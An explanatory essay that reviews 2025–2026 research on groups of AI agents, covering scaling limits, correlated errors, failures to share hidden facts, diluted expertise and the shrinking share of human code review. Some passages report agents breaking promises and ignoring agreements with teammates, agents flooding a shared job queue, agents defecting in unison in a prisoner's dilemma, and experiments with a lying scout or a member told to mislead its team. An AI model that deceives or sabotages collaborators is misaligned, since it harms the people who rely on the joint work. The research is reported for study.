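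Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns, and their formula predicts about 157 for a group of ten. They conclude that when more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each has too little reasoning left to do its part well. This is convincing for a budget of a few thousand tokens, but a developer with a larger budget could give each agent many more tokens.

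### Error growth and the 45 per cent rule

Structure also affects how far mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. The figure was 4.4 for centralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid ones, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 17.2 for independent agents. An orchestrator can stop a bad result before other agents build on it, while independent agents have no such check.

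Independent groups failed 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for single agents, which is about 1.2 times as often. The 17-fold figure for error growth is therefore not a ratio of failure rates. This measure of error growth also did not predict performance by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for the groups' other characteristics. It helped predict performance mainly when combined with how well a single agent did.

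Groups whose members checked each other's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent groups made 4.6 per cent more. But centralised groups completed 46.3 per cent of all tasks, almost the same as single agents (46.6 per cent), so they must have lost elsewhere what they gained from checking. Hybrid groups also had a relatively high rate of failures that a single agent cannot have, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments.

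The most reliable predictor of a group's value was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of a task set, adding agents usually didn't help. A group can only gain on tasks that the single agent would fail, but it uses computing to communicate on every task. If the agent solves 90 per cent of tasks alone, a perfect group can add only 10 points, whereas at 35 per cent it could add 65. Stronger models therefore gain less from working in groups on the same set of tasks.

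The threshold correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. The office tasks are an exception, because single agents solved 62.9 per cent of them and debate still raised the score. The software repair and command-line sets also had only 20 tasks per configuration, so each score could be off by about 20 percentage points. Some of the pattern may be luck, since a single agent that happens to do well on 20 tasks leaves its group less room to improve. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a structure and don't claim it is universal.

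Groups may also still be useful as models improve. The 45 per cent refers to a model's score on particular tasks, and people tend to give better models harder work. On an unsolved problem in mathematics, almost any model's chance of success is far below 45 per cent, so the rule gives no reason to prefer a single agent there.

### Questions that need one chain of reasoning

Tran and Kiela tested questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the writer of a film's source novel went to school. They ran four models with total budgets of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens, excluding prompts and final answers. A single agent spent the whole budget on one chain of thought, while five kinds of group divided the same budget among their agents. These included a relay in which agents worked in turn and passed notes forward, a debate between two agents, and a group that made separate attempts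 from which a judge picked the best.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Relay | Debate | Separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

These are averages over four models and two sets of questions. Tran and Kiela discount the groups' lead at 100 tokens because neither a single agent nor a group could do any useful reasoning with so few. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was ahead, but by 10,000, debate and separate attempts had nearly caught up. The relay stayed about 4 points behind. It is the fairest test of passing messages because it follows one line of reasoning, as the single agent does, but its agents have to write down each stage for another to read.

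The token budget was a cap, so agents could use less than the full amount. On the harder questions with a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone wrote roughly half as much visible reasoning as the relay and still answered more questions correctly. Google's software reports this reasoning only approximately, but the group probably used more computing than the single agent under equal caps.

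Tran and Kiela also compared the two systems' mistakes on 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single agent was right on 124, only the relay on 72, both on 265 and neither on 714. The single agent tended to explore too little, while the relay considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates but sometimes strayed from the question. Running both systems and always choosing the right answer when either gave it would have scored 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the single agent.

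Debate sometimes beat a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, debate scored 47.0 per cent on the harder questions at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9 per cent for the single agent. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5 per cent, which closed most of the gap. Part of debate's apparent advantage may therefore come from the instruction to think again rather than from the second agent.

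The relay clearly beat the single agent only when Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the source text with blanks or random words. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what an agent finds on the web, hurt both systems but left the single agent ahead. They tested neither tools nor images, so their results don't cover an agent that can run a program or look something up.

### Teams in shared code

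Programming work divides easily, but some of the parts must fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries to test what happens when two agents divide such work. Each agent receives one feature to add and never sees its partner's instructions. In one task, the first agent changes a program so that images can be edited as it saves them, and the second adds a backup to the same saving process. The features are compatible, but the agents have to change overlapping code.

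The agents work on separate machines and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that implemented both features. The average drop across all five models was smaller, at 30 per cent, partly because the weakest models had low success rates even when working alone. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, since pairs usually completed the easy tasks despite poor teamwork, and the single agent also failed the hardest ones.

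Messages reduced direct conflicts between the two sets of changes but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or arrived too late to affect a decision. Agents also broke promises, ignored agreements about where their code would connect, and duplicated work after a warning. In rare cases, they divided the roles or files sensibly and succeeded.

Khatua and colleagues kept the total workload equal but didn't match computing. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising this limit did not help, so the pairs probably didn't fail for lack of resources. However, the design put the pairs at a disadvantage by hiding each agent's instructions and working files from its partner. Human programmers usually have access to both.

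In August 2026, Anthropic tried much larger teams, asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy browser game. The agents shared a forum and a codebase, and proposed changes through pull requests that others could merge. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace people couldn't follow. Giving agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference.

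The models coordinated in different ways. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs by staying out of their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged most of its changes. The trial shows that coordination problems in one generation of models may not persist in the next, but it can't show whether a team was better than a single agent, because Anthropic did not report a single agent's attempt at the game.

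Training may explain some of this improvement. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that earlier reasoning models learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents interrupted their reasoning. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. The models in CooperBench and in Kim and colleagues' experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may underestimate how well teams of agents with this training perform.

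Even if agents worked together better, the results would have to justify the extra computing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in groups of agents that developed applications. Tokens per agent fell as groups grew to about eight members and then rose, while total use rose throughout. If eight agents each use 60 per cent of the tokens that one agent working alone would use, the group uses 4.8 times as many as that agent. Low token use per agent is therefore a poor reason to choose a group of eight, unless the application is better or the user needs it sooner.

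### Hunting for software flaws

A search through a large body of code suits a group better, because one agent's failure to find a flaw doesn't prevent another from finding one. In a second trial, Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a different section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

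The coordinated group therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents about 3. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, while the group could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core. The group found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens in core code, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' 3.

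This could still underestimate the group, because it used some of its 27 million tokens to search elsewhere. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They also chose where to look, which helps if weak code tends to be in neglected places. But independent agents with the same freedom might have looked there too. A fairer test would let both groups search everywhere with 27 million tokens, so that only the forum and the peer review differed.

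Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. But those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found, while the group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed. The choice of model also mattered, as a coordinated group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

### More agents or more time

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, included tests of different group sizes. Understanding AI reports that going from 1 agent to 10 brought the largest improvement, and that further gains were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

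This roughly matches the N^λ formula for diminishing returns. If λ is 0.5 to 0.7, as Ord estimates, ten agents would need 6 to 10 hours to match what a hundred do in two hours, and would use a third to a half as much computing.

But the formula assumes that a single agent can keep making progress for as long as it runs. In practice, its context may fill up, or it may get stuck on a bad approach.

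Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, released a paper on 17 September 2026 that gives some evidence on this question. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had ample time and resources. In one case, only the team finished the task. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. It is still an open question, according to the newsletter, whether the result extends beyond a few examples.

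This is the most direct evidence against the view that copies add only speed, but it leaves the cause uncertain. A team gets several fresh starts, and one of its agents may avoid getting stuck where the single agent did. Independent attempts would provide the same benefit without communication. A single agent that periodically restarted from its own notes might also avoid the problem of a full context. To show that communication created the new ability, researchers would have to compare the team with independent attempts, a restarting agent, and one long uninterrupted run.

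### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The most famous result from a group of AI agents concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can develop a singularity in finite time. TechSpot explains that a singularity is a point where the mathematical model breaks down, and that the result doesn't mean real water or air would do anything impossible.

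Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work began on 1 September, when OpenAI staff heard rumours that two other Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They assigned the remaining problems to a new internal model that OpenAI says is significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes, with groups trying different approaches, at a cost of millions of dollars. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* gives OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to find the solution and 130 billion output tokens.

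That is about 13 million tokens per agent, or 2,700 times as many as an entire group had in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Their finding that agents in larger groups run out of tokens for reasoning therefore doesn't apply here.

OpenAI spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. This makes a gap in the reasoning much less likely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the problem the Clay Institute posed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as resolved, while Smithsonian Magazine says only that AI may have solved it. The Institute considers awarding a prize only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof.

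Even a correct proof wouldn't show that the collective was necessary, because OpenAI has published no comparable run with one agent. Brown thinks the group deserves less than 10 per cent of the credit. His judgement is somewhat credible because he would have more to gain by praising his own specialty, but his employer also benefits when people admire its model.

The percentage is hard to interpret, however. If the proof needed both a strong model and thousands of attempts, then removing either would have prevented it, and no percentage split of the credit would reflect that. It is more useful to ask how long a single agent would have taken. If coordination wasted none of the group's effort, one agent working at the same pace would need about 100 years to put in the same hours. Ord's values of λ imply that much of the group's effort was redundant and that one agent would need only about one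 to six years. A thousand agents would need 12 to 18 days and at most half the computing the group used.

These figures are a rough guide, because they apply an estimate for a different model to a much larger group and assume that one agent wouldn't get stuck during those years. They do show why OpenAI might have paid for 10,000 agents even if Brown is right. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes him calling it a "very expensive process", but the alternative was to wait while two human scientists worked on the same problem. OpenAI also admits it can't rule out having trained on data from two outside researchers' use of its products. If their work helped, the agents and the model both deserve less credit.

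### Which tasks favour a group

A single agent usually does better on tasks in which each step depends on the last. Planning, following a chain of facts and making closely connected changes to one program all require an agent to keep the whole problem in view. Splitting such tasks among agents adds messages but allows little parallel work. A second agent may still be useful as a critic, but the developer should first check whether asking the same agent to reconsider works equally well.

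The case for using a group is strongest when its members can gather separate pieces of evidence and combine them at the end. Financial analysis is the clearest example. The group's advantage should grow when the material is too long for one agent to read carefully, and shrink as models get better at using long contexts. An orchestrator that checks the results is usually worth having, especially if one wrong figure could spoil the whole report.

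Making many attempts helps when searching for software flaws or proofs, but the agents may only need to talk to each other to share tools or avoid searching the same place.

The main uncertainty is whether many instances beat one on long projects with reliable intermediate checks. Such projects resemble scientific research more closely than short benchmarks do, and the Microsoft–Berkeley result suggests that a team can sometimes complete one that a persistent single agent cannot. If further tests confirm this, the strongest case for AI collectives will be in projects where agents can verify one discovery before building on it. Without such checks, a large group may have more opportunities to build on a mistake.

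## Do copies correct or repeat each other's errors?

Copies of one model often make the same mistake, and when they do, they can't catch it in each other's work. Even when one agent recognizes the mistake, the others often outvote it or settle for a compromise instead of accepting the correction.

### How alike copies are

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, agents repeatedly made the same choices. In an early version of its game-building trial, 18 of the 30 agents that started work at the same moment created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly submitted a story titled "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build impressive things, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.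 Although the agents in this group could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Such duplication is mostly harmless, but it causes problems when agents compete for something. Anthropic had a group of agents share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Hofstadter expected players who reason alike to make the same choice, and these agents did, but defecting together was the wrong choice.

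The agents' similarity may not fully explain why they flooded the queue. In a queue without rules, anyone who asks less often than the others loses their place, so a very mixed group might flood it too. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. But it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

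Context can greatly change a copy's behaviour. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 copies of a small model, each of which decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had done so. An agent shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. By measuring one agent's responses in every such situation, Baumann and Starnini could predict how far posts would spread through the network. This is an advantage of using copies, since you can't predict how a crowd will behave by testing one person. But the agents had no memory and made only a yes-or-no choice, so predicting a group of agents on a long project would be much harder.

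### Do other companies' models make different mistakes?

The obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. (This team, based mainly at Cornell University, is separate from the other two led by a Kim.) On a test with three wrong options per question, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another test, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

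Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. This suggests that models may not become more independent judges as they improve. The problem may be less serious than it looks, because examiners choose wrong options that are tempting. Two good models will also agree on an answer marked wrong if the answer key contains an error.

Shared errors still undermine checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked them independently. Some of those without interviews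 may have been poor candidates by any standard.

Begin, Gho and colleagues measured the correlation between models' errors directly in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). They asked small models from four families to choose between a true statement and a false one on subjects people often get wrong. Groups of 5 to 40 copies that traded predictions in a market were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the three models' errors were even more closely correlated. The last column of the table uses the formula for the effective number of independent judges.

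| Group | Error correlation | Ten members are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Small models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |

These figures come from different sets of questions, so small differences between them don't mean much. Forecasting errors also tend to be correlated, because good forecasters are surprised by the same unlikely events. But this is true of people too, and their errors still seem to be much less correlated than those of AIs.

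Begin and colleagues traced part of the sameness to preference training, in which developers teach a model to favour answers that people prefer or a scoring program rates highly. In the Tulu 3 family, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, so developers would lose accuracy by skipping it. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

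### The hivemind dispute

Models also resemble each other in open-ended work, where no single answer is correct. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each. They used a program to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity to each other above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

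In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute how much these scores prove. They point out that two responses to the same request will resemble each other just because they share a subject. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared subject does not explain all of the similarity.

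Jiang and colleagues also had no human responses for comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses were much more alike. The critics found plenty of repetition too. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the responses compared it to a river. But less common ideas did appear, and changing the instructions reliably increased variety. Users can therefore get some different ideas by changing their instructions, without waiting for developers to change how they train models.

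### When the decisive facts are scattered

Even if agents know different things, they still have to share that knowledge in discussion. Psychologists test this with tasks called hidden profiles, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts that only some members know favour the right one.

Suppose four agents must hire either Ana or Ben, and every fact counts equally. All four know the same three good things about Ben. Each also knows one good thing about Ana that the others don't. Each agent sees three points for Ben and one for Ana, so if they voted immediately, all four would choose Ben. If they first shared everything they know, Ana would lead by four points to three.

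Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials per model. The agents discussed each task and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. The other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, though some of their failures may have been tied votes. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in sharing the facts and believing them.

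Human groups have this weakness too. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which human groups talked more about what everyone already knew than about what only some members knew, and were much less likely to solve hidden profiles than groups with complete information. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks on which groups of language models fail in similar ways. Mythos 5's large lead suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but the results don't show whether general ability or a particular part of its training made the difference.

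Agents must also know when not to believe each other. In a second test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent would eventually notice that one scout contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

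Anthropic notes that more trusting agents would do better on hidden profiles but worse with the liar, and more suspicious agents would do the reverse. Agents need to judge each claim by how it fits with the other information they have. The fact about Ana is new but contradicts nothing the other agents know, whereas the lying scout's reports conflict with what honest scouts say.

### Why teams dilute their experts

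*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group does better when it knows which member to follow. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and the researchers compared the ranking with NASA's. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasoning. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79 per cent larger than the expert's would have been alone. It was 82 per cent larger when the researchers told the team who the expert was. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

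The transcripts suggest that teams lost accuracy by compromising with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the spacesuits already controlled temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side. A teammate acknowledged the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more made significantly larger errors, and teams that deferred to the expert made smaller ones. The gap in accuracy between team and expert also grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents.

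The same habit gave teams some protection against sabotage. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to mislead the others, the result barely changed. But this protection depends on how many members are misleading. In the study by Begin and colleagues, a debate among nine honest agents and one misleading one was right 74 per cent of the time, slightly better than a single agent's 70 per cent. With nine misleading agents and one honest one, it was right 44 per cent of the time.

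The ranking exercises used two small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of 100 questions.

| Question set | Best single model | Team | Team told who was strongest | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
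| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline result, that teams fell short by 6 to 41 per cent, compares them with the last column. That is a harsh standard, since it counts a question as solved even if only one member was right, perhaps by luck. Ordinary teams were about level with the best single model except in mathematics. Teams given a hint about which member was strongest on each question beat it on four of the five sets. No real team would have that hint, because the researchers worked it out from the correct answers, but the result does show that mixed teams have useful knowledge they usually fail to use.

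### The flag game's mixed teams

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) found in *Flag Game* that talking made groups of GPT-4o agents more accurate on average at identifying a flag's country, even though large groups tended to split. The split was often between the right country and one with a similar flag, such as France and Peru, which both have vertical bands of red and white. Small groups were more likely than large ones to agree on the wrong country. Agents talked in randomly chosen pairs and remembered at most eight messages, so no agent in a group of 64 could remember most of the others' views.

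The best teams combined GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4. Working alone, the two models were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the colours it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag could not have contained them. But as a manager that saw only the other agents' reports, GPT-5.4 chose the right country 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o.

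Instructions made an even larger difference. When every agent could see all the reports, better guidance on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54 to 81 per cent. But when agents talked in pairs, mistakes spread if the instructions encouraged them too strongly to rely on each other. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results directly to working systems, because the game is a deliberately simple model.

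### Two million agents with little to say

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a test of whether large numbers alone produce collective intelligence. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks there from accounts that looked ordinary, and the network's more than two million agents were free to reply or not. The tasks had three levels, each testing something that the harder levels depend on.

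| Level | Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 98.4% | 0.14% of discussions reached the right answer |
| Combining information | Solve a school maths problem with its facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Basic interaction | Continue a sequence of numbers | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments were correct |

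Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 7 per cent of the exam questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 15.7 per cent. The network did worse mainly because many questions received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions produced 3 right answers, while the two models working alone got 5 and 7. With so few questions, the difference could be chance. But about three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise or expressions of interest.

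The agents were capable of more, since 11 of the 12 comments that tried to solve one of the maths problems succeeded. Popular posts elsewhere on Moltbook attracted more replies, but the conversations were hardly any longer. The comparison with single models is somewhat unfair, because Li and colleagues told those models to answer the questions, while nobody had asked the agents on Moltbook to do anything. The study is good evidence that having many agents isn't enough to make a collective, but it provides little evidence about agents that share a task.

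Agents with a shared task talk more, but they may not combine their findings. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded over 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that all used the same model. As groups grew, agents handed out more subtasks and contradicted each other more, but did not combine their findings at the same rate. Task success improved when Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that made agents merge their results whenever too many had piled up.

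### Where groups gain from variety

The best result for groups comes from creative work. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six problems. The AI teams' ideas were more creative than those of single agents, and 1.5 standard deviations more creative than those of human teams. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an AI team's idea would score higher than a human team's about 86 per cent of the time. The advantage came from novelty, while the ideas were about equally useful. Teams did better when their conversations ranged widely instead of staying on one theme.

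This is consistent with the evidence that models think alike, because each idea can be more original than what a human team would suggest even if a thousand AI teams produce many versions of the same few ideas. A company that needs one good idea should care mostly about originality, but a society that gets most of its ideas from AI should worry about the repetition. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that, across 20 topics, groups of different models working as equals produced a wider range of ideas than any arrangement based on a single model.

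### How much mixing models helps

On questions with right answers, combining different models usually helps only modestly. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* estimates how many independent agents would match a very large debating team. Using three model families instead of one raised that number from 1.2 to 1.8 on science questions and from 1.7 to 2.9 on arithmetic problems.

Mixing different models sometimes improves accuracy and sometimes reduces it. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed groups of eight outscored groups made up of the best single model by 14 percentage points on formal logic. But in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined two small models did worse than teams of the better model alone in six of eight comparisons. Choosing models for their differing errors as well as their ability seems to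 help. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams picked this way consistently outperformed teams picked for ability alone.

A mixed team also needs a good way to choose between its members' answers. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that variety helps only if this choice is accurate enough, and does harm otherwise. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60. Both are right on 50, and at least one is right on 80, so a judge that always chose the correct answer when there was one would score 80. Only one model is right on 30 of those questions, and a judge that picked at random there would score 65 on average, which is worse than using the better model alone. The judge has to choose correctly on more than 20 of those 30 questions for the team to outscore the better model.

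## What holds global problems back?

Most of the tests described so far end once somebody has the right answer, but global problems rarely do. A promising drug still has to go through trials in patients, and a sound plan for cutting emissions still needs the cooperation of governments that would each prefer someone else to pay. Even a very capable collective of AI instances might therefore achieve little on a problem held back by something other than a shortage of thinking.

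### How much faster discovery can go

Suppose that a share s of a project's time goes on work that AI can't shorten, and that AI makes the rest k times faster. The project as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1−s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the factor approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. This is the bottleneck rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

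A ten-year drug programme that includes six years of trials has an s of 0.6. If agents do the other four years of work ten times faster, the programme takes 6.4 years, about 1.56 times faster. If they do that work instantly, it takes six years, 1.67 times faster. The tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects in biology would require everything AI can't shorten, trials included, to take up no more than a tenth of the present total time.

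The rule limits the speed of one programme, but the number of successes per year could still rise. If better models of disease raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Agents might also shorten the trials by finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that predicts whether a patient will recover. But regulators would first need evidence from other trials that the sign is reliable.

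Research in some fields, such as mathematics, involves almost no waiting. OpenAI's agents and staff needed 105 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and translate the proof into a form a program could check. Such speed is unusual. A new battery has to survive years of use, and a power line needs permits and workers. The value of a thousand extra researchers therefore depends heavily on how soon they can find out whether they are right.

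### Where the extra output goes

Software development shows what happens when only one stage of a job speeds up, because AI already writes much of the code and most steps leave a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised developers' activity by 40 per cent. Interactive coding agents brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But releases of finished software rose by only about 30 per cent.

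Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula for output with this elasticity is

Y = [a·C⁻³ + (1−a)·H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where Y is releases, C is coding, H is human work such as testing and deciding what to build, and a is the weight of coding. All three quantities start at 1. If coding rises to 2.8 while human work stays the same, releases rise by 30 per cent when a is about 0.57. With that weight, even unlimited coding would raise them by only about 33 per cent. The calculation is rough, since people may move from writing code to testing it, but it suggests that these developers already have most of the benefit that faster coding alone can bring.

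Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The new apps may still be valuable, since people have limited time for apps and a better one may take users from a worse one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure inside one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The study's preferred estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times, because other things at the company changed over the same months.

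Total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of people reviewing the changes grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reversals and follow-up fixes did not become more common, so quality probably did not fall suddenly. Slower damage, such as a growing body of code that nobody understands, would not show up in those figures. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer code collections but by only 12 per cent in those begun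 before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so most of it may come from a few very active accounts.

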